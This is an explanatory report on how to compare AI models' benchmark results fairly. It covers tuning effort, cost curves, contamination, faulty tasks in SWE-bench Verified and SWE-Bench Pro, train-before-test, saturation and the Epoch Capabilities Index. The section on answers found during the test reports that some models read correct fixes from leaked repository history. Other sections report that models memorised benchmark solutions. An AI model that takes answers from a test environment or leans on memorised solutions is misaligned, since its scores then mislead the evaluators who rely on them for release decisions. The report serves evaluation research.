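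These proportions would leave as few as 100 of A and B's 500 tasks for the final score. The standard error of A's 80% would then rise from 1.8 points to 4.0, and a four-point lead would be only about one standard error even in a paired comparison. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute size of the tuning set usually matters more. Tuning on 100 tasks and keeping 400 for the final score seems better, since it lowers the standard error to 2.0 points. Another option is to tune on a different benchmark of the same kind and keep all 500 tasks for the final score.

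The split should also keep related items in the same set. If tasks from one of SWE-bench Verified's 12 projects were in both the tuning and evaluation sets, testers could fit the prompt to that project's conventions and mistake the higher score for a general improvement.

Each model should get the same tuning effort, measured in hours, money or the number of configurations tried. The log lets readers check this. If developer A's log shows 40 configurations for its own model and two for developer B's, the gap in scores may partly reflect the difference in tuning. In a dangerous-capability test, a log with only two entries for the developer's own new model is also a warning sign, because the test may understate what the model can do.

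A log of the configurations tried can show whether the last few changes still raised the score, though it can't rule out a better configuration. If the twentieth configuration raised the score by as much as the second did, the testers stopped too early, and their result is a lower bound on what the model can score.

### Score against cost

Even with a good protocol, testers have to stop adding compute at some point, and where they stop can determine which model scores higher. The scores below are invented, but they end with the same 80% and 76% used earlier.

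| Spending limit per task | A's model | B's model | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.25 | 50% | 64% | B by 14 points |
| $1 | 60% | 70% | B by 10 points |
| $4 | 70% | 74% | B by 4 points |
| $16 | 80% | 76% | A by 4 points |

A's model gains ten points each time the limit quadruples. B's starts higher but gains less with each quadrupling. The two models would tie at 75% with a limit of about $8. A could publish both models' scores at $16, and B could publish them at $4. Each developer would then show its own model four points ahead in an honest test that treated both models identically.

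A single score for each model would not show how their ranking changes with spending. B's model is the better choice for a customer who can spend $1 on each task. An official worried about well-funded attackers should look at the right-hand end of the chart, where A's model is ahead and still improving.

Evaluators can produce such a curve without a separate run for each budget. McFadyen and colleagues ran each attempt once with a very large token budget and recorded how many tokens the model had used when it first succeeded. The score at any smaller budget is the share of attempts that succeeded within it. This may slightly underestimate performance at small budgets, because a model might have succeeded with fewer tokens if it had been told about the tighter limit.

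The researchers also calculated whether a curve had levelled off, from the gain over the last doubling of the budget:

growth at the limit = (score at the limit − score at half the limit)/log₁₀ 2.

Growth is measured in percentage points per tenfold increase in the budget, and anything under 1 point was treated as weak. With a $16 limit, A's model gains 5 points over the last doubling of the budget, or about 17 points per tenfold increase. B's gains 1 point, or about 3 points per tenfold increase. Neither curve has levelled off, so even A's 80% is a lower bound. On AISI's narrow cyber tasks, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens.

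Higher spending doesn't guarantee a higher score when the models and harnesses differ. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that on Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on websites, Claude Sonnet 4 in one harness scored 40% and cost $1,577 for the whole benchmark, while GPT-5 in another scored 42% for $171. A launch table that showed only the scores would make the two systems look similar.

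The cost axis can show tokens or money. Tokens make a test easier to repeat, but developers split text into tokens differently and charge different prices for them. Money is closer to what a customer or an attacker cares about, but prices change. It's best to record both. If prices later fall to a quarter of their current level, $4 will buy what $16 buys now, and readers can find the new score for a $4 limit at the $16 point on the existing curve, without another test.

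Irregular proposes a related measure, the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If an attempt costs $10 and 5% of attempts succeed, a success costs $200 on average. That is very little for a working attack on a valuable target, even though a 5% score looks low. AISI and Irregular found that as the token limit increases, the cost per success first falls, then rises because more of the extra tokens go to attempts that would fail anyway. An attacker who knows this would stop each attempt near the limit where the cost per success is lowest and start another, so a test that calculates it at only one limit can make attacks look more expensive than they are.

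## Checking for leaked answers and faulty test items

Suppose A and B agree on a harness and a budget, and A's model still leads by 80% to 76%. A's model may have seen some of the solutions during training or found them on the test machine. The tests may also have rejected correct patches from B's model. Someone has to look at the tasks and at how the models solved them, because more runs and a better harness don't fix these problems.

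### How answers reach a model

The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from public GitHub projects, so anyone collecting training data from the web can pick up the bug reports, fixes and related discussions. *SWE-Future* (2026), a paper on generating new coding tasks, warns that this material can enter pretraining, fine-tuning and the synthetic data that developers generate with other models. A developer who chooses between versions of a model by their benchmark scores also fits the model to the benchmark a little, even if no task gets into the training data.

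If A's and B's models have seen the same solutions equally often, both scores rise and the gap between them stays roughly right. The gap goes wrong when one model has had more exposure. Suppose a model would solve a share p of the tasks unaided and has memorised the solutions to a random share m of them. Its score rises by

m(1 − p),

because it would have solved a share p of the memorised tasks anyway. If A's model is really a 76% model, it would need to have memorised about 83 of the 500 tasks to reach 80%. If it happened to memorise only tasks that it would otherwise fail, 20 would be enough.

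Models don't always memorise the solutions they see in training. *The Contamination Paradox* tries to explain why some studies find that leaked test data matters a lot and others find that it hardly matters. It proposes that memorisation depends on how many parameters a model has and how much memorising the test would reduce its training error. Models that train on a great deal of text for their size, as leading models do, may gain almost nothing from a leak. But the gain grows with the number of copies of the leaked material in the training data, and fixes from popular software projects probably exist in many copies.

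A developer can also train a model on tasks that only resemble the benchmark. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a systematic method, which ranks web documents by similarity to benchmark examples and trains on the highest-ranked ones. Even those documents had a similarity of only about 0.5, out of a maximum of 1, to the nearest benchmark example. The model gets relevant practice without seeing the answers, and a search for copied tasks would probably find nothing.

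Finally, a model can find an answer while taking the test, for example in a file that the benchmark's makers forgot to delete. This leaves traces in the record of what the model did, so it is much easier to catch than an answer learned in training.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations or to flaws in the benchmark, so it had experienced software engineers review the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every flaw they reported.

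OpenAI concluded in February that 59.4% of these tasks, or about 82, had faults that made them "extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or human". In about 49 tasks, the tests required details that the description never mentioned. The tests for one task, from the Python tool pylint, import a function named `get_annotation`, so a model that solves the problem with a function of another name fails. In about 26 tasks, the tests checked for extra functionality, usually because the original programmer had fixed several things at once and the task described only one of them. About seven tasks had other faults. Three experts had reviewed each task when OpenAI created the benchmark, and they missed these faults.

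OpenAI also found signs of memorised answers, first in its own models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required an `edit_only` parameter that the task description didn't specify, and GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that the Django framework had added the parameter around version 4.1. Strict tests make memorisation more useful, because a model that has read the original fix can supply an unstated name that a better programmer who hasn't read it wouldn't know.

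To see how widespread this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task in the benchmark. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the task, the tests and the correct fix, and allowed it 15 turns to draw out whatever the other model had memorized. A judge model rated each reply for new details specific to the task. If the evidence looked strong, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed the answer.

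All three models reproduced the original fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identification number, produced details of the description and the fix, including line numbers.

These results don't show which developer's model is the most contaminated. OpenAI left out reasoning models and acknowledges that the three models it chose probably differ in capability. It published striking examples but no rates. It also reports that models do better on tasks they have seen, without saying by how much. The 59.4% applies only to the tasks that were hard for o3, not to all 500.

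### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. In its probe, OpenAI had found fewer and milder signs of memorisation on that benchmark, and no model had reproduced a complete fix.

A day later, a post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reported an audit of 100 random tasks from the new benchmark. The most common fault was that tests were too lenient. One task required that users be able to register without an email address, but both of its tests supplied one. Another task's tests could be passed only with a wrong answer, because the benchmark had copied them from the project at a time when it had the same bug. One test checked whether 3 is "not one of" a list that doesn't contain 3, and expected the answer "false".

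OpenAI carried out its own audit that summer. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then inspected each flagged task, ran its tests and read earlier attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. This process classed 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) as broken. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one faulty task that asked for a single space where the hidden test expected two.

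OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the withdrawal to July 8, the same week GPT-5.6 Sol was released.

OpenAI had something to gain from this. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex tool had scored 31 points on SWE-Bench Pro in Artificial Analysis's tests, compared with 64 to 84 on other benchmarks. But a commenter on the LessWrong post, who reported auditing the whole benchmark, found that 15 to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable because of unclear descriptions or overly narrow tests. Excluding the tasks OpenAI classed mainly as too lenient, its two counts come to about 23% and 25%, which is reasonably close to the commenter's range for such a subjective exercise.

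The engineers saw only tasks that the filter had flagged. Including some unflagged tasks would have helped to find faults that the filter missed and to measure how often engineers call an ordinary task broken.

### What the faulty tasks do to the scores

The table shows how many faulty tasks a high-scoring model must have passed. The calculation uses the 95.5% listed for Claude Mythos 5 on SWE-bench Verified, and the top score at the time of the audit on SWE-Bench Pro.

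| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro, agents' count | SWE-Bench Pro, engineers' count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the benchmark | 500 | 731 | 731 |
| Tasks judged faulty | 82 (16.4%) | 200 (27.4%) | 249 (34.1%) |
| Remaining tasks | 418 (83.6%) | 531 (72.6%) | 482 (65.9%) |
| High score | 95.5% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Tasks passed | about 478 | about 587 | about 587 |
| Fewest possible passes on faulty tasks | about 60 | about 56 | about 105 |

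On SWE-Bench Pro, the top model passed about 587 tasks, but the engineers left only 482 unchallenged. Even if the model passed all 482, it also passed at least 105 that they considered broken.

The model could have passed some of the 105 tasks without cheating. A lenient test accepts an incomplete fix, and the engineers saw leniency as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. Even if the model passed all of those, at least 36 of its passes were on tasks with some other main fault, such as a hidden requirement. The model may have guessed the requirement from the surrounding code, remembered the original fix, or found that fix on the test machine. The engineers may also have judged some tasks too harshly. The total score can't show which of these happened.

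An honest model could score above 65.9%, or above 83.6% on SWE-bench Verified, because a strict test rejects many correct solutions but the model can still happen to write one that it accepts. SWE-bench Verified also probably has more than 82 faulty tasks, because OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 often failed. Tasks with lenient tests are easy to pass, so the audit would have missed most of them.

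The 82 faulty tasks are about four times as many as the 20 tasks that separate A and B. If A's model passed 20 more of the faulty tasks than B's because it had seen more of the original fixes, the two models would be level on the other 418. Strict tests may also have rejected more valid patches from B's model than from A's, or more from A's than from B's, in which case A's true lead is larger than four points.

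Removing the faulty tasks and rescoring both models would settle much of this. But as Ganhotra points out, OpenAI published its findings without labelling the individual tasks, so nobody else can rescore the models this way on either benchmark.

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified partly to assess how well models can act autonomously, which counted towards a risk level in its safety framework at the time. Memorised fixes and lenient tests make a model look more capable than it is, while overly strict tests, like too little elicitation, make it look less capable. Underestimating capability is the more dangerous error in a release decision.

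### Answers found during the test

SWE-Bench Pro has another flaw, in the containers its tasks run in. Each container is a sealed copy of the project with everything needed to run it. The containers included the project's full version history, with changes made after the bug report, so the correct fix was on the same disk as the bug.

Datacurve, the company behind DeepSWE, reviewed attempts at SWE-Bench Pro and judged that Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 had read the answer in more than 12% of them, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5*. A summary of a conference talk, published by AI Engineer (2026), gives rates of 25% for Opus 4.6, 18% for Opus 4.7, about 1% for Gemini models and zero for GPT models. These rates include unsuccessful attempts to use the repository history, and the summary doesn't give the number of runs. Datacurve in effect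 promotes its own benchmark as the cleaner alternative, so it helps that others have also looked into the problem.

Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues at Amazon's AWS AI Labs found in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) that the leaked history raised pass@1 by up to 6.9% for the affected models. They matched or beat 61 of 66 published scores with a single harness of their own. Four of the five scores they couldn't reach were on SWE-Bench Pro, and leaked history is one possible reason.

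If a shortcut adds several points to one developer's scores and none to another's, it can easily reverse their ranking. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its coding index because some models had copied fixes. The Decoder reports that Codex with GPT-5.5 then rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which scored 73. Some of that change may come from other differences between the two tests, so it doesn't measure the effect of copying alone.

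If a model reads the history, its score no longer measures how well it fixes bugs by itself. Reading the history isn't obviously dishonest, since a programmer who takes over a bug would sensibly check whether someone has already fixed it.

Answer leaks through a repository's history are easy to fix. When Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified, it deletes all history after the original bug report and blocks network access. Testers who have already run the benchmark can search the transcripts for commands that read the history, then rerun the affected tasks. Developers who report a SWE-Bench Pro score in a launch table should state which containers they used.

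### Ways to test for contamination

The most direct method is to search the training data for the benchmark's tasks. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) does this fairly thoroughly, comparing 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks. It looks first for identical passages, then for near-duplicates, and then for tasks that mean the same thing in different words. The later steps are necessary because paraphrased test items get past filters that look for matching text, as *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work.

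Even this search leaves out the benchmarks' reference answers, so it wouldn't find a training document that contained only a solution. It also can be run only by the developer. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that developers should publish how much their training data overlaps with the tests, and report that most models lack these figures. Outsiders need methods that work without the training data.

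**Fresh or private items.** A model can't have memorised a task that didn't exist when it was trained. According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE's task writers made up their tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects concerned, so the answers aren't in any public code. But new tasks may also be harder or easier than the old ones. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both did far worse on OpenAI's newer version of ExploitBench, and nobody outside the company can tell how much of the drop came from contamination and how much from difficulty.

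Comparing the two models' drops partly controls for the new tasks being harder. Suppose A's model falls from 80% on the old tasks to 60% on 100 new ones, and B's falls from 76% to 62%. If the new tasks were harder for everyone, both models should fall by similar amounts, so the extra six-point drop suggests that A's model had an unfair advantage on the old tasks. But the standard error of that six-point difference is about 5.2 points, even with paired results, and it would take about 400 new tasks to make the difference statistically significant. A's model might also be worse at the new kind of task for reasons unrelated to memorization.

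Fresh tasks also become less useful over time. Published solutions can enter the next model's training data, and developers who repeatedly test against the same private set will gradually fit their models to it.

Testers can check for leaked answers by changing the names, numbers or phrasing of an item and seeing whether the score falls. This works only if the new version is as hard as the old one, which is easy to ensure for an arithmetic problem but difficult for a bug in a large program. *Benchmark Contamination*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, says that the company chooses its detection method according to whether it can make equally hard copies. Rewording also fails to catch a model that has learned the solution well enough to recognise it in other words, or that trained on paraphrases.

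In a **completion probe**, testers give a model the start of a test item and see whether it can supply the rest. OpenAI's 15-turn questioning is an elaborate version of this. An exact match on a long, arbitrary passage is strong evidence that the model has seen the item before. A failed probe is weak evidence that it hasn't, because a model may remember which file to change without being able to recite the fix. Even an exact match doesn't show that the model needed its memory to solve the task.

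Anthropic checks models' solutions for signs of memorization. *SWE-bench*, another summary of the Mythos Preview card, describes how a Claude model compares each patch with the original fix and estimates the probability that the patch was memorized. The Claude model gives heavy weight to identical comments and little to code that any competent programmer would write. If any model's patch is flagged, Anthropic removes that problem from every model's score. At the standard cut-off, this removed 8 to 15% of the problems and reduced Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points.

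That is decent evidence that memorisation didn't produce the whole lead, and removing the same problems for every model is fairer than removing them only for the model flagged for memorising them. But both models came from Anthropic and may have had similar training data, so a lead between models from different developers could shrink more. A 3.5-point reduction would also remove nearly all of A's lead over B.

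**Comparison by date.** If a model does much better on problems published before its training data ends than on later ones, it has probably seen some of the earlier ones. LiveCodeBench allows this comparison because it records when each of its coding problems was published. The later problems may just be harder, though. Another check sorts problems by how closely they resemble training data. Ganhotra cites a 2024 study of two older coding benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, which found performance gaps of 32 to 62.5% between the most and the least similar problems. Common kinds of problem are probably also easier, so contamination doesn't explain all of that gap.

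Dates are even less reliable for comparing models. Newer models tend to beat older ones on public benchmarks, which could be because the benchmarks leaked, the models are better, or developers have learned to train for that sort of test.

### Giving every model the same training

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, propose training every model for the test instead of trying to catch developers who do so. They compare this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at high altitude had an advantage. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and soon all serious athletes were doing it.

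The team tested 56 openly available models on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It estimated how much better newer models did than older ones with the same amount of pretraining computation, using the equation

score = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r.

C is the amount of computation, and c is the amount at which models begin to beat guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the rest, r is the score from guessing, and α is the gain from more computation. The main quantity is θ, the newer models' advantage, which was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

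The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The older models improved a lot and the newer ones only a little, which nearly eliminated the newer models' advantage. On GSM8K, models moved by an average of 7.7 places in the ranking, and one moved by 21.

Leaked answers don't seem to explain the original gap. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no advantage in the usual format, in which the tester checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation. When the team presented the same questions as multiple choice, a large gap appeared. The newer models' advantage apparently came from training in answering multiple-choice questions rather than from greater knowledge.

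In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They used Kendall's tau to measure how well the benchmarks' rankings agreed. Tau is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they agree on only half of the pairs of models. Equal training raised the average tau from 0.52 to 0.76, which means that the average share of pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order rose from about 76% to about 88%.

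Equal preparation may remove real differences between models along with artificial ones. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, offer some evidence against this. They compared a Qwen mathematics model with versions that other researchers had fine-tuned for reasoning. The fine-tuned versions led by an average of 27 points, and equal preparation removed nearly all of that lead. But one model, trained on the output of the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, stayed ahead.

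Wang and Heckel also found that scores depend heavily on the practice material. Fine-tuning one small model on different sets of 1,000 examples changed its MATH-500 score by more than 16%. Their own version of the method uses a single solved example, then has the model practise on the test questions without the answers, treating its own most common answer as correct. The choice of example changed the results by less than 1%. To check that models weren't just fitting themselves to the questions, Wang and Heckel trained them on half of the test and scored them on the other half. The results were nearly identical.

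A score after equal training shows a model's potential. The ordinary score is more useful to customers who will use the model as it comes, and Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting both. For release decisions, the score after training is most relevant to models with downloadable weights, because anyone who wants to misuse one can train it first.

Outsiders can rarely apply the method to closed models, because it requires changing a model's weights, which some companies don't readily allow. The experiments therefore used open models, with at most 70 billion parameters in the first study and 14 billion in the second. It's unclear whether the leading closed models would behave the same way. Many newer benchmarks also lack training examples. A and B could each train their own model on an agreed set of practice tasks and publish the scores from before and after, but everyone else would have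 to trust that both had followed the same procedure.

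## Comparing models near a benchmark's ceiling or across different benchmarks

Suppose A and B each release a stronger model, and their benchmark scores rise from 80% and 76% to 98% and 96%. Even if every task is sound and no answers have leaked, the comparison depends on the 10 tasks that A's model fails and the 20 that B's fails. Developers usually respond by moving to a harder benchmark. If A and B choose different ones, readers have to compare scores from two different tests.

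### Recognising a saturated benchmark

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) calls a benchmark saturated if its top models are statistically indistinguishable and score near the highest the benchmark seems to allow. If the top models are indistinguishable but their scores are still low, it calls the benchmark stagnated. For example, if five models all score around 30% on a mathematics test, their scores may well diverge again once someone finds a better way to train them.

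The ceiling can be well below 100% if some tasks are faulty, so a benchmark may be saturated at 80%. Models that score above human experts can still differ from one another, so reaching the experts' score isn't a sign of saturation.

Akhtar and colleagues also propose an index of saturation, which compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE of the difference, and index = exp(−R²).

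The index is close to 1 if the gap between the two models is small compared with chance error. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating their study, the researchers calculate the standard error as if a benchmark with n tasks had only √n. This can completely change how a single benchmark is classified. If the old 80% were the best score on the 500 tasks and 76% the fifth best, the index would be 0.90, which the researchers class as very high saturation. With the real number of tasks, it would be 0.10, which is low. The researchers found that using the real number hardly changes the order of the benchmarks, but only 18% of them stay in the same saturation class, out of five. The index is therefore better for finding out which kinds of benchmark saturate than for deciding whether a particular benchmark is saturated.

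Nearly half of the 60 text benchmarks in the study were saturated, and older ones were more likely to be. Benchmarks put together by experts took longer to saturate. Keeping the test data private made little difference to saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so that finding is weak.

Epoch AI writes that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, though it can happen faster. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90% of runs at its base difficulty.

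### What a saturated test can still show

If a model fails a test's tasks even with good elicitation, and an attack is at least as hard as those tasks, a developer can argue that the model probably can't carry out the attack. This argument no longer works once the model passes nearly all of the tasks. The developer then has to find a harder test or other evidence, or else act as though the model may be capable of the attack.

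A high score on a saturated benchmark is still evidence that the model has the capability tested, though it doesn't show how much more the model can do. A model that reliably solves a set of laboratory troubleshooting problems, and hasn't memorised the answers, can troubleshoot problems of that kind, even if many other models can too. That doesn't establish that it could help someone make a weapon, which involves much more.

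This also weakens the argument that a new model is no more dangerous than one already on the market if both score 98%, because a far stronger model would score about 98% too.

Whether a benchmark is saturated depends on the models being compared. If leading models score near the ceiling and a small model scores 30%, the small model is clearly weaker, and the benchmark may still be good for ranking small models.

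### How exam boards link different tests

Exam boards face the same problem every year, because they can't repeat an exam and some years' exams are harder than others. They solve it by linking the exams, which works only if the exams have some questions or some students in common.

Suppose this year's exam repeats 20 questions from last year's. Last year's students got 70% of them right, and this year's got 60%. If both groups averaged 65% on the rest of their exam, this year's other questions must be easier, because a weaker group did equally well on them. The exam board can then adjust this year's marks downwards. Alternatively, one group of students can take both exams. If they average 70% on one and 55% on the other, the second is harder, and the board can use each student's pair of marks to work out which marks on the two exams are equivalent.

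Both methods rest on assumptions. The repeated questions have to be as hard the second time, which they won't be if last year's students have passed them on. The two exams also have to measure the same ability. A board could produce a conversion table between mathematics and French from students who took both, but the table would be a poor way to predict a mathematician's French score. And the conversion has to hold for students outside the group whose scores were used to produce it.

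AI benchmarks rarely share tasks, but many models have been tested on several benchmarks, so the models can serve as the shared test-takers. The assumptions are harder to satisfy with models than with students. A model run in a different harness on each benchmark isn't quite the same test-taker, and a leaked benchmark becomes easier only for models trained on it.

The link between two benchmarks is also weak if few models have scores on both. Anthropic keeps its own version of Epoch AI's combined index, with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Its overlap with public data is so sparse that its values aren't comparable with Epoch AI's, according to *Epoch AI*, a web page that summarises part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

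### From scores to ability

Statisticians developed item response theory to compare students who had taken different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* applies it to AI, with whole benchmarks in place of exam questions, and relates a model's score to its ability by the logistic function

score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

C is the model's ability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope α determines how quickly scores rise as ability increases. Solving for ability gives

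C = D + ln(score/(1 − score))/α.

Suppose, using invented values, that developer A reports 80% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 140, developer B reports 50% on another with a difficulty of 165, and both benchmarks have a slope of 0.05. For A, ln(0.8/0.2) is about 1.39, and dividing by 0.05 gives about 28. Adding this to the difficulty of 140 gives A's model an ability of about 168. For B, ln(0.5/0.5) is zero, so B's model has an ability of 165. The models therefore differ by about 3 points of ability, although their published scores differ by 30 percentage points.

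A's small lead depends on the accuracy of both difficulty estimates. If the true difficulty of B's benchmark were 169, B's model would be ahead. Difficulty is hardest to estimate for new benchmarks, because few models do well on them yet. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind Epoch AI's index, says that its method may overestimate the difficulty of new benchmarks, which would overrate models that do well on them.

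The formula also shows what goes wrong near the ceiling. Each pair of scores in the table is two points apart.

| Two scores on the same benchmark | Ability gap at slope 0.05 | Ability gap at slope 0.21 |
|---|---|---|
| 51% and 49% | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 81% and 79% | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| 91% and 89% | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 98% and 96% | 14.3 | 3.4 |

At a slope of 0.05, the new models' scores of 98% and 96% imply an ability gap of about 14 points, nearly nine times the gap implied by scores of 51% and 49%. This apparent lead is large but unreliable, because converting scores to ability magnifies errors by the same factor as real differences.

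Suppose 5 of the 500 tasks have faults that make them impossible to solve. Excluding them, A's model has solved 490 of 495 valid tasks, or 99.0%, and its estimated ability rises by 14 points. B's rises by 6, so the gap grows from 14 points to 22. Chance also affects ability estimates more near the ceiling. The standard error of a score of 98% is 0.6 percentage points, a third of the error at 80%, but it corresponds to about 6 points of ability, compared with about 2 at 80%.

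How bad this is depends on the benchmark's slope. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, so a model needs about 35 more points of ability to go from 20% to 80%. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21, a model needs only about 13. ARC-AGI is better at separating models whose ability is close to its difficulty, but WeirdML stays useful over a wider range of ability.

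### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) places models on one scale by fitting this formula to many benchmarks at once. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* reports 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Epoch AI runs some of the tests itself, including GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath. It takes other results from public leaderboards and, for some older benchmarks, from developers' reports.

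The fit estimates abilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores alone, by finding the values that best reproduce all of them. It allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others, and doesn't use release dates, developers or training compute. It produces a range of plausible abilities for each model, and Epoch AI publishes the average with a 90% interval. The scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so every other value is relative to those two models.

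Epoch AI counts a score of 100% as 99.9% in its index because a perfect score would imply infinite ability. It also includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, so a developer couldn't get a model onto the index by reporting only near-perfect scores.

Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put GPT-6 Astra at 166, Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. By late October, Mantell and Stewart put Fable 5.1 at 166, tied with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and behind GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Epoch AI's November 11 newsletter gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, ahead of GPT-6 Astra, by then at 169. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied Fable 5.2 later that month.

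Fable 5.1 gained two points and GPT-6 Astra three after release. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that new results change the fit for every model, so a model's value can change even if nobody has retested it. Astra's original lead over Fable 5.1 was no larger than these revisions. Anyone comparing two models should take both values from the same version of the index and look at their intervals.

The index makes sense only if benchmarks broadly agree about which models are better. Epoch AI compared the rankings on 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. If abilities follow a bell curve, two benchmarks with that correlation put roughly three quarters of all pairs of models in the same order. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. (The page's description of its methods has these two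 figures the other way round, and mentions 15 benchmarks, but it would be odd if mathematics tests agreed better with coding tests than with each other.)

The correlation probably overstates how well benchmarks agree on the comparisons in a launch table. Some of these benchmarks cover models released over several years, and almost any test will rank a 2026 model above one from 2019. Epoch AI points out that benchmarks might disagree more about models released close together, which are the ones developers compare.

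Selective reporting and unequal set-ups also affect the index, because they affect the scores it uses. Epoch AI tries to limit selective reporting by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, which publish results whether they are good or bad. Its own results can differ a lot from a developer's. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs. At WeirdML's slope of 0.08, such a difference would shift a model's estimated ability by about 5 points if no other benchmark offset it.

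Even an accurate index doesn't have a natural unit. Epoch AI intends a rise from 100 to 110 to be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI progress, argues that the size of these steps depends on modelling assumptions. The same is true of IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. The index is therefore more reliable for ranking models than for claiming that one advance was twice as large as another.

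### Whether one scale hides dangerous skills

A release decision usually concerns a particular kind of harm, but Epoch AI acknowledges that highly specialised models can get a low ECI despite being very capable in their own field. A model that is excellent at breaking into computers but mediocre at mathematics, languages and office work would get a mediocre ECI.

Ordinary models have uneven skills too. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that Claude models scored higher than their overall ability predicted on SWE-bench Verified and lower on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models scored higher than predicted on GeoBench. It also describes an analysis of nearly the same data in which two numbers per model explained most of the variation in scores. The first was close to general ability. The second, which the analyst called "Claudiness", was high for models good at coding and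 poor at vision and mathematics.

Epoch AI calculates separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. According to its *Domain-specific ECI*, the first two keep each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index but estimate a model's ability only from benchmarks in the field. A mathematics score of 160 means that a model does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected for a model with a general ECI of 160. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. Astra led the general index but was behind in software engineering, which matters more for tasks such as writing malicious code.

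The cybersecurity index is the most relevant to dangerous capabilities. It adds cyber benchmarks that aren't in the general index, so Epoch AI can also rate models that have too few results on the general benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart report that the best model with downloadable weights scores about as high on it as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier. This lag helps estimate how soon the public will be able to download models with today's best hacking skills.

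But a score that combines benchmarks from a single field can still hide uneven skills. In cybersecurity, for example, an attacker has to find a weakness and then build an attack that uses it. When Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks to assess Claude Mythos Preview, it noted that they mostly measure the ability to build attacks. A model that was much better at finding weaknesses than at exploiting them could still get an unremarkable score.

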